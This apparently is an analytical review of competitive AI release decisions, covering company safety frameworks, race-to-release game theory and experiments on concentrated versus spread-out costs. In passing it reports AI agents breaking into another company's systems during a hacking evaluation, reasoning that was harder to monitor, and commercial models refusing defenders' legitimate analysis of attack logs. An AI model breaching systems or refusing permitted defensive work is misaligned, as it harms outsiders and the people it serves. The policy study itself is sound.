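# Visible Delay Costs and Diffuse Harm Costs in Competitive AI Release Decisions

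## The release decision and the costs on each side

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models, and each largely decides for itself when a new one is ready for other people to use. If a company releases a model too early, the model may help someone break into a hospital's computers or act in ways its developers did not foresee. Waiting too long loses the company customers and leaves the public without something useful. The company can usually foresee and measure the loss from waiting, whereas the loss from a harmful release is uncertain, tends to come later and falls mostly on outsiders. Economists, psychologists and the companies themselves have produced evidence on whether this difference pushes decision-makers toward release, how strongly, and by what mechanism.

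### How a model gets from training to its users

A model first learns from a very large body of text, and post-training then shapes it into an assistant. Developers test the model alongside this training. A system card is the document of test results that a company publishes with a model, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a typical process. Staff take snapshots of the model during training and also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic runs most of the tests itself, but outside evaluators also test some versions, and their findings inform the launch decision.

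What happens next depends on the company's safety framework, its published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards before it continues training or releases a model. The first framework appeared in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had one. Nine included conditions for halting a deployment and three did not. Eight included conditions for halting development.

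A release gate is a point at which a person or committee, the gatekeeper, must approve a model before it becomes available, and may refuse or postpone. In outline, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has staff test a model and write a report on its capabilities. A model counts as "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and it then needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counts as "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it then needs safeguards during development as well. A second report describes the safeguards and the remaining risk. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient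 and propose others. Its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The committee only advises. OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can do so without the committee. Company leadership appoints the committee's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision. According to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), a board committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns.

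Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the release decision together, and the company must explain in its periodic risk reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The board and an oversight trust must also approve a report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves approval to an unspecified "appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, calls its governance section thin. A release to a few trusted testers may skip the full capability assessment if the governance function accepts the risk.

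The gatekeeper can release the model, release it with limits, postpone it or refuse. These options can overlap. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against making Claude Mythos Preview generally available but gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, so the decision was both a refusal to the public and a limited release. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of a single model, one for everybody with extra safeguards and the other for vetted users. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in a model called Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several weeks in which the company delayed parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first keeping the most advanced security uses for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed the same day that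 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so the release went ahead with a known risk, as releases generally do.

### How the two costs differ

The delay cost is what the company or society loses because a release happens later. The harm cost is the expected loss from a release that turns out to be harmful, which is the probability of harm times its size. A cost is visible if it comes soon and people can measure it and trace it to one decision. A cost is diffuse if it spreads over many people or a long time, or is hard to trace. The delay cost and the harm cost differ in when they occur, how easily people can measure and trace them, how likely they are, and who bears them.

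The simplest difference is timing. Delay starts to cost money on the day the model would have gone on sale, while harm from a release begins only when someone misuses the model or it goes wrong in a setting nobody tested. Harm can also occur before release. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems during a hacking evaluation at OpenAI (the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident).

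The effects of delay are much easier to measure than the harm it prevents. When OpenAI slowed its training that summer, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training and estimated that monitoring takes up roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors. There is no such figure for the harm avoided. The safety numbers that companies do publish describe the model's behaviour. Astra, for example, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, against 59% for the model before it. These rates are useful, but estimating the harm from break-ins would also require knowing how many attackers will try, how often, and what their victims stand to lose. Tests also miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal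 use of a model exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had not caught. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

A postponement is also easy to trace, because it has a date and usually a person who asked for it. A harmful outcome is harder to trace because it typically has several causes, such as an attacker who wrote the request, a trick that got past the safeguards, and a victim who had not installed an update. Another company's model might also have served the attacker just as well. Some incidents can be traced directly to a developer, as the Hugging Face one was, and this matters for the argument about excessive caution below.

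The costs also differ in likelihood. A delay almost certainly costs something, whereas severe harm from any single release is improbable. If the chance of severe harm were one in 200, a gatekeeper who approved every release would look right 199 times out of 200, whether or not the policy was good. People may also learn less from near misses than they should. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, remarks that the Hugging Face incident is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

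As for who bears the costs, it helps to separate what the company pays from what everyone pays, the company included.

| | Delay cost | Harm cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** (the company) | Lost sales, customers who move to a rival, a missed launch date, idle staff and computers | Repairs, lost reputation, lawsuits and fines, withdrawal of the model |
| **Social** (everyone, the company included) | Benefits that users go without in the meantime, plus the part of the company's loss that no rival gains | All the damage, including what falls on people who never used the model |

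The difference between the two harm cells is an externality, the part of a cost that falls on people other than those who decide. It can be very large. A company can lose its reputation and capital, but harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe could exceed what most companies can pay.

The delay column is less obvious. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month's delay costs a company $200 million in profit and that a rival with a similar product picks up $150 million of it. The company has lost $200 million. Society has lost $50 million, plus whatever users lose by having a somewhat worse product or none. Market share that goes to a rival is largely a transfer, and a company that counts all of it as a reason to hurry is counting something that society, on the whole, does not lose. (The picture changes if the rival is more careless, because risk then moves along with the customers.)

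Users also bear a delay cost, and it is as diffuse as many harms. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Nobody can say which patient will die because a model came out in October instead of September, and that patient would never know to complain. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. If a defender finds a flaw a month late and an attacker finds it first, that is also a cost of caution. The contrast between a visible delay cost and a diffuse harm cost therefore holds best from the company's point of view. For society as a whole, delay and release both have large costs that are hard to see.

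### Three explanations for a tilt toward release

If gatekeepers do release too early, there are at least three possible reasons. The gatekeeper may misjudge the harm, which is a bias. The company may judge the harm correctly but not bear it, which is the externality again. Or the gatekeeper may expect a personal reward for shipping, such as a bonus or promotion, which is an incentive problem inside the company.

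A little notation keeps these apart. Suppose a delay lowers the probability of a harm of size *H* by an amount *r*, and costs society *D*. Society gains from waiting if

*r* × *H* > *D*,

and the value of *r* at which the two sides are equal is the break-even risk reduction. The gatekeeper works with other numbers: an estimate *e* in place of *r*, the fraction *s* of the harm that the company would pay, the company's own delay cost *C*, and the weight *B* of any personal reward for shipping on time. The gatekeeper waits if

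*s* × *e* × *H* > *C* + *B*.

Bias means that *e* is smaller than *r* (or that the gatekeeper underestimates *H*). The externality means that *s* is below one. A personal incentive means that *B* is above zero. Rivalry raises *C*, which includes customers lost to competitors and can therefore exceed *D*. But *C* leaves out what users lose by waiting, so it can also be less than *D*, in which case the company has too little reason to hurry. Whether these effects together favor releasing too early or too late is an empirical question.

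Each explanation predicts something different. If bias is at work, people should release too early even when they would bear all the harm themselves. Their private forecasts should underestimate the harm that later occurs, and a more vivid presentation of the same facts should change their decisions. If the externality is at work, the company may go ahead with a release even when its forecasts are accurate, but a law or contract that makes it pay for the harm should change its behaviour. Such a company should also guard most carefully against harms to itself, such as theft of its models. If a personal incentive is at work, gatekeepers within the same company, with the same evidence and liability, should approve more releases when their promotion depends on the launch. The clearest sign of a personal incentive would be a release from which the company itself could expect to lose.

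In practice the explanations overlap. Someone whose bonus depends on a launch may sincerely come to believe that the harm is unlikely, and a researcher who compares forecasts with outcomes would then record a bias caused by the bonus. To separate the explanations, the researcher would have to change the reward, hold the evidence fixed and see whether the forecast changes.

Company documents do little to show which explanation is right. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks specify who decides, but not how those people earn their pay or promotions. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and Amodei warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. These remarks establish that a conflict exists, but they fit the externality and the personal incentive about equally well, and the remarks could be true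 even if everyone judged the risk correctly.

### The opposite hypothesis

There is a reasonable argument that the incentives favor delay instead. Suppose a model helps someone carry out an attack with identifiable victims. Journalists and legislators will ask who approved the release, and it may have been one person. A firm that gets a security fix a month late because a model was held back will not attract the same attention. An official who fears blame then has reason to hold back models that would do more good than harm, much as critics say drug regulators do with new medicines.

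Some of what AI companies do looks like excessive caution. Anthropic writes that the automated filters on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some benign uses "out of an abundance of caution". OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal obligations, that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. But a sensible gatekeeper would also choose a wide margin if errors on one side did far more harm than errors on the other. Blocked requests alone therefore cannot establish that caution has gone too far. That would take an estimate of the harm avoided, which nobody has.

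Both hypotheses may also be right, but about different harms. Fear of blame should make gatekeepers careful about sudden disasters with a traceable cause, but it should do little to make them careful about harms that build up slowly with no clear author. OpenAI's rules partly fit this pattern. OpenAI tracks a risk under its Preparedness Framework only if the harm is measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and the 2025 version moved persuasion out of the framework. The legal document does cover manipulation of the public, but there OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after deployment to testing beforehand. A gatekeeper who follows these rules may be strict about the risk of a cyberattack and still have very little to justify a delay when the harm is a gradual distortion of public opinion.

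## Models of when competing companies release too early

Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a release by a month for extra testing costs $200 million and reduces the chance of a $50 billion harm. The delay benefits society if it lowers that chance by more than 0.4 percentage points ($200 million divided by $50 billion). If testing cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents $250 million in expected damage, which is more than the delay costs.

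If the company would pay only 5% of the damage, it has $2.5 billion at stake instead of $50 billion, and waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of harm by at least 8 percentage points. If the gatekeeper also gives the harm half the weight it deserves, the probability must fall by at least 16 points.

Most of that increase comes from the externality, which multiplies the threshold by 20, while the misjudgment only doubles it. Misjudgment alone would raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 points, enough to change the decision in a close case like the month of testing, but in few others. For misjudgment to have as large an effect as the externality, the gatekeeper would have to give the harm a twentieth of its proper weight. This ranking depends on the company bearing only 5% of the harm; if it bore half, the two factors would be equal. The factors also multiply each other, so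 a misjudgment that adds 0.4 points at a company that bears all the harm adds 8 points at one that bears a twentieth of it.

A delay cannot reduce the probability of harm below zero. With a threshold of 8 points, if the initial chance of harm is one in 200, the company therefore loses money on this delay even if it makes the model perfectly safe, although society would still gain.

The thresholds also depend on the cost of waiting. If $150 million of the company's loss is a rival's gain, as in the earlier example, and users lose nothing, society's break-even drops to 0.1 points while the company's stays at 8. A bonus that makes the gatekeeper treat a missed date as a further $50 million loss raises the gatekeeper's break-even from 16 points to 20.

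The calculation takes the cost of waiting as given, but in a race that cost depends on when the rival releases, and the rival is making the same calculation.

### A game of release dates

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two companies that each choose when to release an AI system. An AI system's quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the harm it causes falls as quality rises. The first company to release gets a share α of the market, between half and all of it, and the other gets the rest. Money earned later is worth less. Neither company pays for the harm.

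In Qi's worked example, quality after time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*), so each unit of time closes about 63% of the remaining gap to a perfect model (the improvement rate γ is 1). The discount rate is 0.1. The value of the whole market to a company that releases at *t* is then

V(*t*) = e^(−0.1*t*) × (1 − e^(−*t*)).

A company without rivals releases when this is highest, at about 2.40. Now suppose that two companies both plan to release at 2.40 and split the market equally. Either of them could release a moment sooner, with practically the same model, and take α instead of half. The other company can foresee this and go sooner still. The undercutting stops only when being first with a poor model is worth no more than being second with a good one:

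α × V(*t*) = (1 − α) × V(2.40).

The right-hand side contains 2.40 because a company that has already lost the race has nothing left to hurry for.

| | First release | Quality (maximum 1) | Harm (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.005 |
| One company, no rival | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| Rival, α = 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Rival, α = 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Rival, α = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

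Even a 60–40 split of the market cuts development time by 70% and makes the first model almost 30 times as harmful. With more competitors, the first release comes even earlier. If a third company joins, and the first to release still takes 60% while the other two share the rest, the first release moves from 0.72 to about 0.28. Market data would be needed to determine how large the first-mover advantage is for real AI models.

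Qi divides society's loss into a part caused by the externality and a part caused by preemption. A lone company ignores harm but has nobody to race, so Qi attributes the loss from releasing when a lone company would to the externality, and any further loss to preemption. With α = 0.7 and a weight of one on harm, welfare is 0.705 at the social optimum, 0.702 if both companies release when a lone company would, and −0.587 in the race. Preemption therefore accounts for 1.289 of the 1.292 lost.

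Qi's split looks like the opposite of the break-even calculation, where the externality dominated, largely because the two label losses differently. About two thirds of the loss that Qi assigns to preemption is extra harm to outsiders, which the companies can disregard only because they do not bear it. In Qi's model, a tax on each release equal to the harm moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.78 and recovers 54% of the lost welfare, far more than it could if the externality were as trivial as the split suggests.

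The split also depends on the assumption that whatever makes a model more valuable also makes it safer. In this game, a lone company improves its product for commercial reasons, which also removes nearly all the harm. That is plausible for errors and crude misbehavior, but much less so for hacking ability, where more development can make a model both more useful and more dangerous. OpenAI slowed work on Astra because the model might be too capable, not because it was unfinished. If safety takes separate work that customers do not pay for, a lone company has little reason to do it, and the externality becomes more important.

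Qi labels the paper preliminary and incomplete, and one of its main claims does not match its equations. Qi states that both companies release together at the early date, but the equation that fixes this date assumes that the second company waits until 2.40. Waiting is the better choice for the second company. With α = 0.7, releasing together is worth about 0.15 to each company, whereas coming second with a better model is worth 0.21. If the second company waits, society's loss roughly halves, to about 0.65. Qi also cites a cluster of four frontier releases in November 2025 as confirmation that rivals release together, but the equation implies one early release followed by a long gap.

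A minimum quality standard works best in the model, because a company that may not release below a quality of 0.93 gains nothing from hurrying. The standard requires a regulator who can measure quality, and Qi points out that the European Union has had repeated delays in writing its technical standards. Voluntary commitments have no effect unless rivals can observe and punish a breach. If they can, the commitments also work well, since both companies can then wait until 2.40 to release.

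Qi concludes that mandatory waiting periods backfire, but the game's equations do not support this. Under the rule Qi considers, a company must announce that a model is finished, stop working on it and then wait before releasing it. Qi argues that companies would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait, and so release a worse model on the old date. A wait of half the original development time would then lower welfare from −0.587 to −1.144. However, the wait reduces the value of going first and the value of going second by the same factor, which cancels, so companies would still announce at 0.38 and the public would get the same model later. Qi accepts that a wait could help if developers were free to improve the model in the meantime. The game therefore provides no good argument against mandatory waiting, though there may be good arguments elsewhere.

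### The earlier race models

The timing logic in Qi's game comes from work by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in 1985 on when firms adopt a new technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began the formal study of AI races that sacrifice safety. In its model, each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a fixed level of safety between zero and one, rather than a date. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing, from zero, where the team does not care who wins, to one, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

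A team that cuts safety slightly wins more often, but when it wins it is more likely to cause a disaster. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the two effects balance at

safety = range of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than one. The range of capability indicates how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. With a range of one and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams brings it down to zero.

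In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes the race more dangerous, which they did not expect. A leader who can see a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. For two teams with full enmity and a capability range of two, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

In this model, the winning team loses everything if there is a disaster, and nobody underestimates the probability of one. The teams are reckless anyway, because taking more care makes another team more likely to win. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar result when companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can. In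 their model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

### When rivals can hold back

If a disaster would ruin every company, each has some reason to slow down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when two profit-seeking rivals could sustain this restraint without government enforcement. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to advance, from a complete stop to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays level with safety research or behind it. If that company gets ahead, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits, and this generally becomes more likely the further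 ahead of safety research it gets. The companies can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety research.

Let *a* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, *b* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum. The outcome then depends on the effective hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster threatens a pair of racing companies:

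- Below (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the companies cannot sustain pacing. The expression is the extra profit growth they both get from racing, and the danger is too small to outweigh it.
- Above (1 − *g*)*a*, permanent racing is no longer stable. A leader gives up profit growth at this rate by slowing down alone, and the danger is now large enough to make even that worthwhile for a while.
- Between the two values, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each company expects of the other.

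Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 and *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. Two level companies each earn 0.40 per unit of their initial profit if they pace together and 0.345 if they race. But a leader that slows down, lets its rival catch up and then finds that the rival never meant to slow down earns only 0.340. The difference of 0.005 between the last two payoffs is enough to keep both companies racing when each expects the other to race.

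Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient companies all favor restraint, while secrecy undermines it. If rivals learn about a model only when a company deploys it, the company can race unseen until then and build a lead before they respond. At intermediate levels of danger, companies keep pacing themselves only if this delay is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track companies' internal models. Information about rivals helps when it lets a company see a breach and respond to it. Armstrong and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from a model in which teams make one choice and cannot react to each other.

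Monitoring is only a partial remedy. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study companies for which stopping is permanent. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic indicated that they would favor a pause if everyone else paused. In the model, that shared preference can prevent disaster only if each company quickly learns that the other has stopped and trusts it to be rational. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a company that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

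Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that even an enormous danger would restrain companies already in a race. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rival is about to release an AGI with a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost each company $1 trillion. A company that lets the rival go first expects to lose $100 billion. If it goes first itself, at the same risk, it also wins a prize of, say, $50 billion, so it does better by releasing even though it still expects to lose $50 billion. If the catastrophe becomes ten times worse, both options get worse by the same amount and the choice stays the same. Tan calls the conditions under which companies release at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows with the size of the catastrophe because the expected loss rises while the incentive to go first does not fall.

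Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's disagree because they make different assumptions about whether one company's restraint reduces the total risk. In Tan's game the rival goes ahead regardless, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's the rival can see the restraint and reciprocate. Tan compares the result with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable once the cost of a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan says the results differ because the earlier model describes the choice before a race begins. Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing. This seems too strong for an ordinary model release, because companies that release second still find customers and can respond to rivals, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are closer to the present industry. Tan's would become realistic if executives came to believe that one system would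 decide the contest permanently.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits. A harm that is spread across millions of outsiders and leaves the industry's revenue intact gives them no reason to slow down, however large it is. The mutual restraint in these models is therefore least useful against diffuse harm.

### When waiting does harm

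In the models discussed so far, a longer wait always means less harm. This can fail when an AI model is useful to both attackers and defenders. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Commey considers who goes without a model that a company withholds. An intelligence agency or a rich criminal group may steal the model, train a copy on its outputs or use a foreign equivalent. Volunteers who maintain free software usually have none of these options. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the model gives the attackers a head start.

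In Commey's baseline, attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. A year after the decision to withhold, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one anyway. Releasing the model at once would therefore add 39 percentage points to the attackers' access and 50 to the defenders'.

This does not make release the right choice. Casual attackers have no other route to the capability, so they gain nearly all of it from a release. Nobody can recall a model that people have copied. If defenders are instead quick to find substitutes and attackers are slow, release can add several times as much to attackers' capability as to defenders'.

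Commey compares four policies: keeping the model under the company's control, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it for download immediately with safeguards, and doing so with minimal safeguards. At the baseline, a 1.72-year head start for defenders performs best, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year limit of the search. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, immediate publication with safeguards performs best in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and immediate publication with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change when Commey narrows or widens the input ranges, with the share for continued control varying from 7.7% to 32.3%.

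The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 shows how model refusals can hinder defenders. The company's staff wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with an open model on their own machines. Commey points out that nobody has measured how often this happens.

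A head start protects people only if the selected defenders put the model to use before attackers find a substitute and before the company publishes it. In Commey's baseline case, the probability of this is about 72%. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. A company might still want one, because controlled access brings in subscriptions and data even if it protects no one. Commey concludes that companies may restrict access too much for this reason, or publish too freely to undermine a competitor while outsiders bear the harm from misuse.

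*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines the defender's head start more closely. A defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit. If both sides get a better model on the same day, both work faster, but users still take just as long to install the patch. In the calibrated model, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves defenders hardly better off. Withholding the new model from everyone doesn't help either, because the two sides still have equal tools and defenders need to get the better model first. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

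The 168-day figure is weakly supported. Data on how quickly users install patches come from industry, but the estimates of what each AI model can do come from a panel of five "experts", all played by GPT-5.1. No public data exist on the cost of delay, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose one at which the decision was not trivial. With one software flaw in the game instead of two, the best head start is only 12 weeks (84 days). The finding that some head start is better than none is better supported, since it held in 80% to 95% of random draws from the panel's estimates.

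Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers stay one model generation behind for the whole window. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated attacker would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days, so the real protection would probably be weaker. They also make the generous assumption that the AI company counts the defenders' welfare in full. Even so, they note that the company can choose a shorter head start than would be best for society, because it also counts its own cost of delay.

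A delay can make the harm more likely, which gives it a negative *r* in the break-even calculation. No such delay is worthwhile, and a gatekeeper who refuses one is neither biased nor careless. Whether *r* is negative for a particular model depends mainly on how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes, which nobody has measured.

### Early release without bias

The companies in all these race models calculate correctly, yet most of them still go too far or too fast. In *Racing to Ruin*, rivals that can observe each other perfectly will go at most as far as a single company would if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. Neither rival actually believes this, but someone who saw only how far the companies went could easily conclude that they did.

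An early release therefore doesn't show whether the gatekeeper misjudged the harm, since a company in the same race would release early with or without a bias, though probably earlier with one.

The race models also complicate the test for personal incentives, which was to look for releases that the company itself expects to lose from. The companies in Tan's game make such releases even with no bonuses involved, because letting the rival win would be worse. A release therefore suggests a personal incentive only if it leaves the company worse off than letting the rival go first would have. The models cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because they treat each company as a single decision-maker and leave out the gatekeeper's own pay and career.

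The models also cannot establish how large the tilt toward release is. In Qi's model, the first release moves from 0.72 to 0.20 as α rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the curve linking development time to harm is an assumption. To test whether people also give too little weight to harm that is spread out, researchers have to remove the rival, hold the costs fixed, and change only how the harm is distributed or described.

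## Experiments on concentrated and spread-out costs

A person who chooses alone, with no rival and no bonus, may still give too little weight to a harm because it is spread out. To explain this, Kőszegi and Szeidl (2013) propose in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* that people pay most attention to whatever differs most between their options. Someone comparing life in California and the Midwest thinks about the weather and forgets the many things that are much the same in both places.

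### One large cost and many small ones

In the theory, every option has several attributes, such as the money a buyer pays in a given month or the welfare of a given person. A fully rational person adds up the utility from all of them. A person who focuses maximizes a weighted sum instead,

*g*(Δ₁) × *u*₁ + *g*(Δ₂) × *u*₂ + … ,

where *u*₁ is the utility from the first attribute, Δ₁ is the gap between the best and the worst option on that attribute, and *g* is a function that rises with the gap. The weights affect the choice but not what the person later experiences, so a choice that the weights reverse is a mistake by the person's own standards.

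Kőszegi and Szeidl give the example of a laptop that costs either $899 now or $39 a month for 24 months, a total of $936. Ignoring interest, paying at once is better. But the buyer chooses the installments if *g*(899) × 899 is more than *g*(39) × 936, where *g* is the weight the buyer gives each payment. This happens if the single payment gets only about 4% more weight than each installment. If the choice were between $899 now and one payment of $936 next month, the buyer would correctly choose to pay $899, because the two costs are equally concentrated.

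The same thing can happen when the small costs fall on other people. For example, a taxpayer can gain $80 by evading tax, which costs 1,000 other people ten cents each, or $100 in all. A taxpayer who cares about each of those people as much as about themselves should pay the tax. In the model, this taxpayer evades it if the $80 gets over 25% more weight per dollar than the ten-cent losses, yet would not steal $80 from one person who would lose $100 as a result. The taxpayer is not selfish, but an observer would probably attribute the evasion to selfishness, which is the externality explanation.

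A release can have the same structure. In an invented case, a delay would cost the company $2 million in one quarter, while releasing now would cost 30,000 outsiders $100 each. A gatekeeper who values the outsiders' money as highly as the company's should wait, because the outsiders would lose $3 million in total. With focusing, the gatekeeper releases if the company's single loss gets more than one and a half times the weight, per dollar, of the outsiders' small losses.

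The tilt shrinks when people decide many cases together. If the taxpayer had to decide whether 100 people should evade, each of the 1,000 others would lose $10 instead of ten cents, and the larger loss is harder to overlook. By this reasoning, a company that sets one rule for its next twenty releases should take scattered harm more seriously than a company that considers each launch separately.

Focusing can also favor delay. If a release would badly damage one hospital, and waiting would deprive each of several million users of a small convenience, the harm is the concentrated cost. The theory is less clear about large but unlikely disasters. Kőszegi and Szeidl use expected values, so a one-in-200 chance of losing $1 billion attracts about as much attention as a certain loss of $5 million, and they accept that this misses much of how people think about risk. In a related theory by Pedro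 Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, people compare outcomes scenario by scenario and can give too much weight to a very bad outcome in one unlikely scenario. The two theories can therefore make different predictions about the kind of harm that worries AI companies most.

### Testing the theory with dull work

*Concentration Bias in Intertemporal Choice* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2021) tested this bias in a laboratory when direct evidence for it was still lacking. Subjects could earn a restaurant voucher, valid on a single day, by first doing dull online work on eight other days. Each task was to turn six numbers into six letters using a code that changed every time. The compulsory part was 115 to 143 tasks a day, which took 28 minutes on average.

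The researchers first measured how many extra tasks each subject would do on each workday, considered separately, for a voucher worth about €3 more. They then offered all eight raises together, €23.80 in total, in return for extra work on all eight days. Someone who would do 40 extra tasks on any one day for one raise should be willing to do 40 a day for the whole set. The 100 subjects in the main condition accepted about 38 extra tasks a day when they considered the days separately and about 76 when they considered them together.

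Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues report a smaller headline increase, 22.4%, because they measure it against the whole day's work, including the compulsory tasks. Counting only the extra work, the amount subjects were willing to do roughly doubled. If every extra task is equally unpleasant, the subjects gave the scattered work about half the weight they gave the voucher, the same misjudgment assumed in the earlier break-even calculation. The doubling is somewhat uncertain because about a quarter of the subjects accepted every offer, and the estimate for them relies partly on an unpaid question about how much further they would have gone. If they would have gone no further, the average increase is still 32 tasks a day.

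These subjects bore all the consequences of their decision and competed with nobody, so neither an externality nor a race can explain the result. Fatigue or a change of mood cannot easily explain it either, because a control group that faced one of the single-day choices a second time did not accept more work. The experiment therefore meets the first condition for bias, that people choose badly even when they alone bear the consequences.

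In another version of the experiment, subjects saw the voucher's value as a sum of nine small amounts instead of a single figure of €31.30. The voucher and the work were the same, but the effect fell from 22.4% to 7.5%. A gatekeeper who sees a revenue loss as one number and the possible harms as a dozen separate scenarios is in much the same position as the subjects who saw the single figure. The obvious remedy is to add up the harms as well. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues recommend this for public health campaigns, which could state the total lifetime cost of treating a disease, but they tested only breaking up the concentrated benefit.

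The bias also appeared when the reward was a donation to charity (13.5%), and in a second experiment about money. In that experiment, 185 people divided a budget between an earlier and a later payment, and they put less into whichever payment came in installments. The shift was 3.7 percentage points with two installments, 6.6 with four and 8.1 with eight. The bias grew by less with each doubling, so extrapolating to a harm spread over a million people would be unwise. *Replication Report*, a later reanalysis, reproduced the main results from the original data. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but the reanalysis did not test whether a new group of people would behave the same way.

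The results are evidence against a rival theory called relative thinking, in which large differences on one attribute make people less sensitive to it. But all the outcomes were certain, and the experiments spread them over time instead of over people. In the release decision, the harm is uncertain and falls on other people. The experiments therefore don't show whether a gatekeeper would also halve the weight of a possible $100 loss to each of 30,000 strangers.

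### A team judged by its launch date

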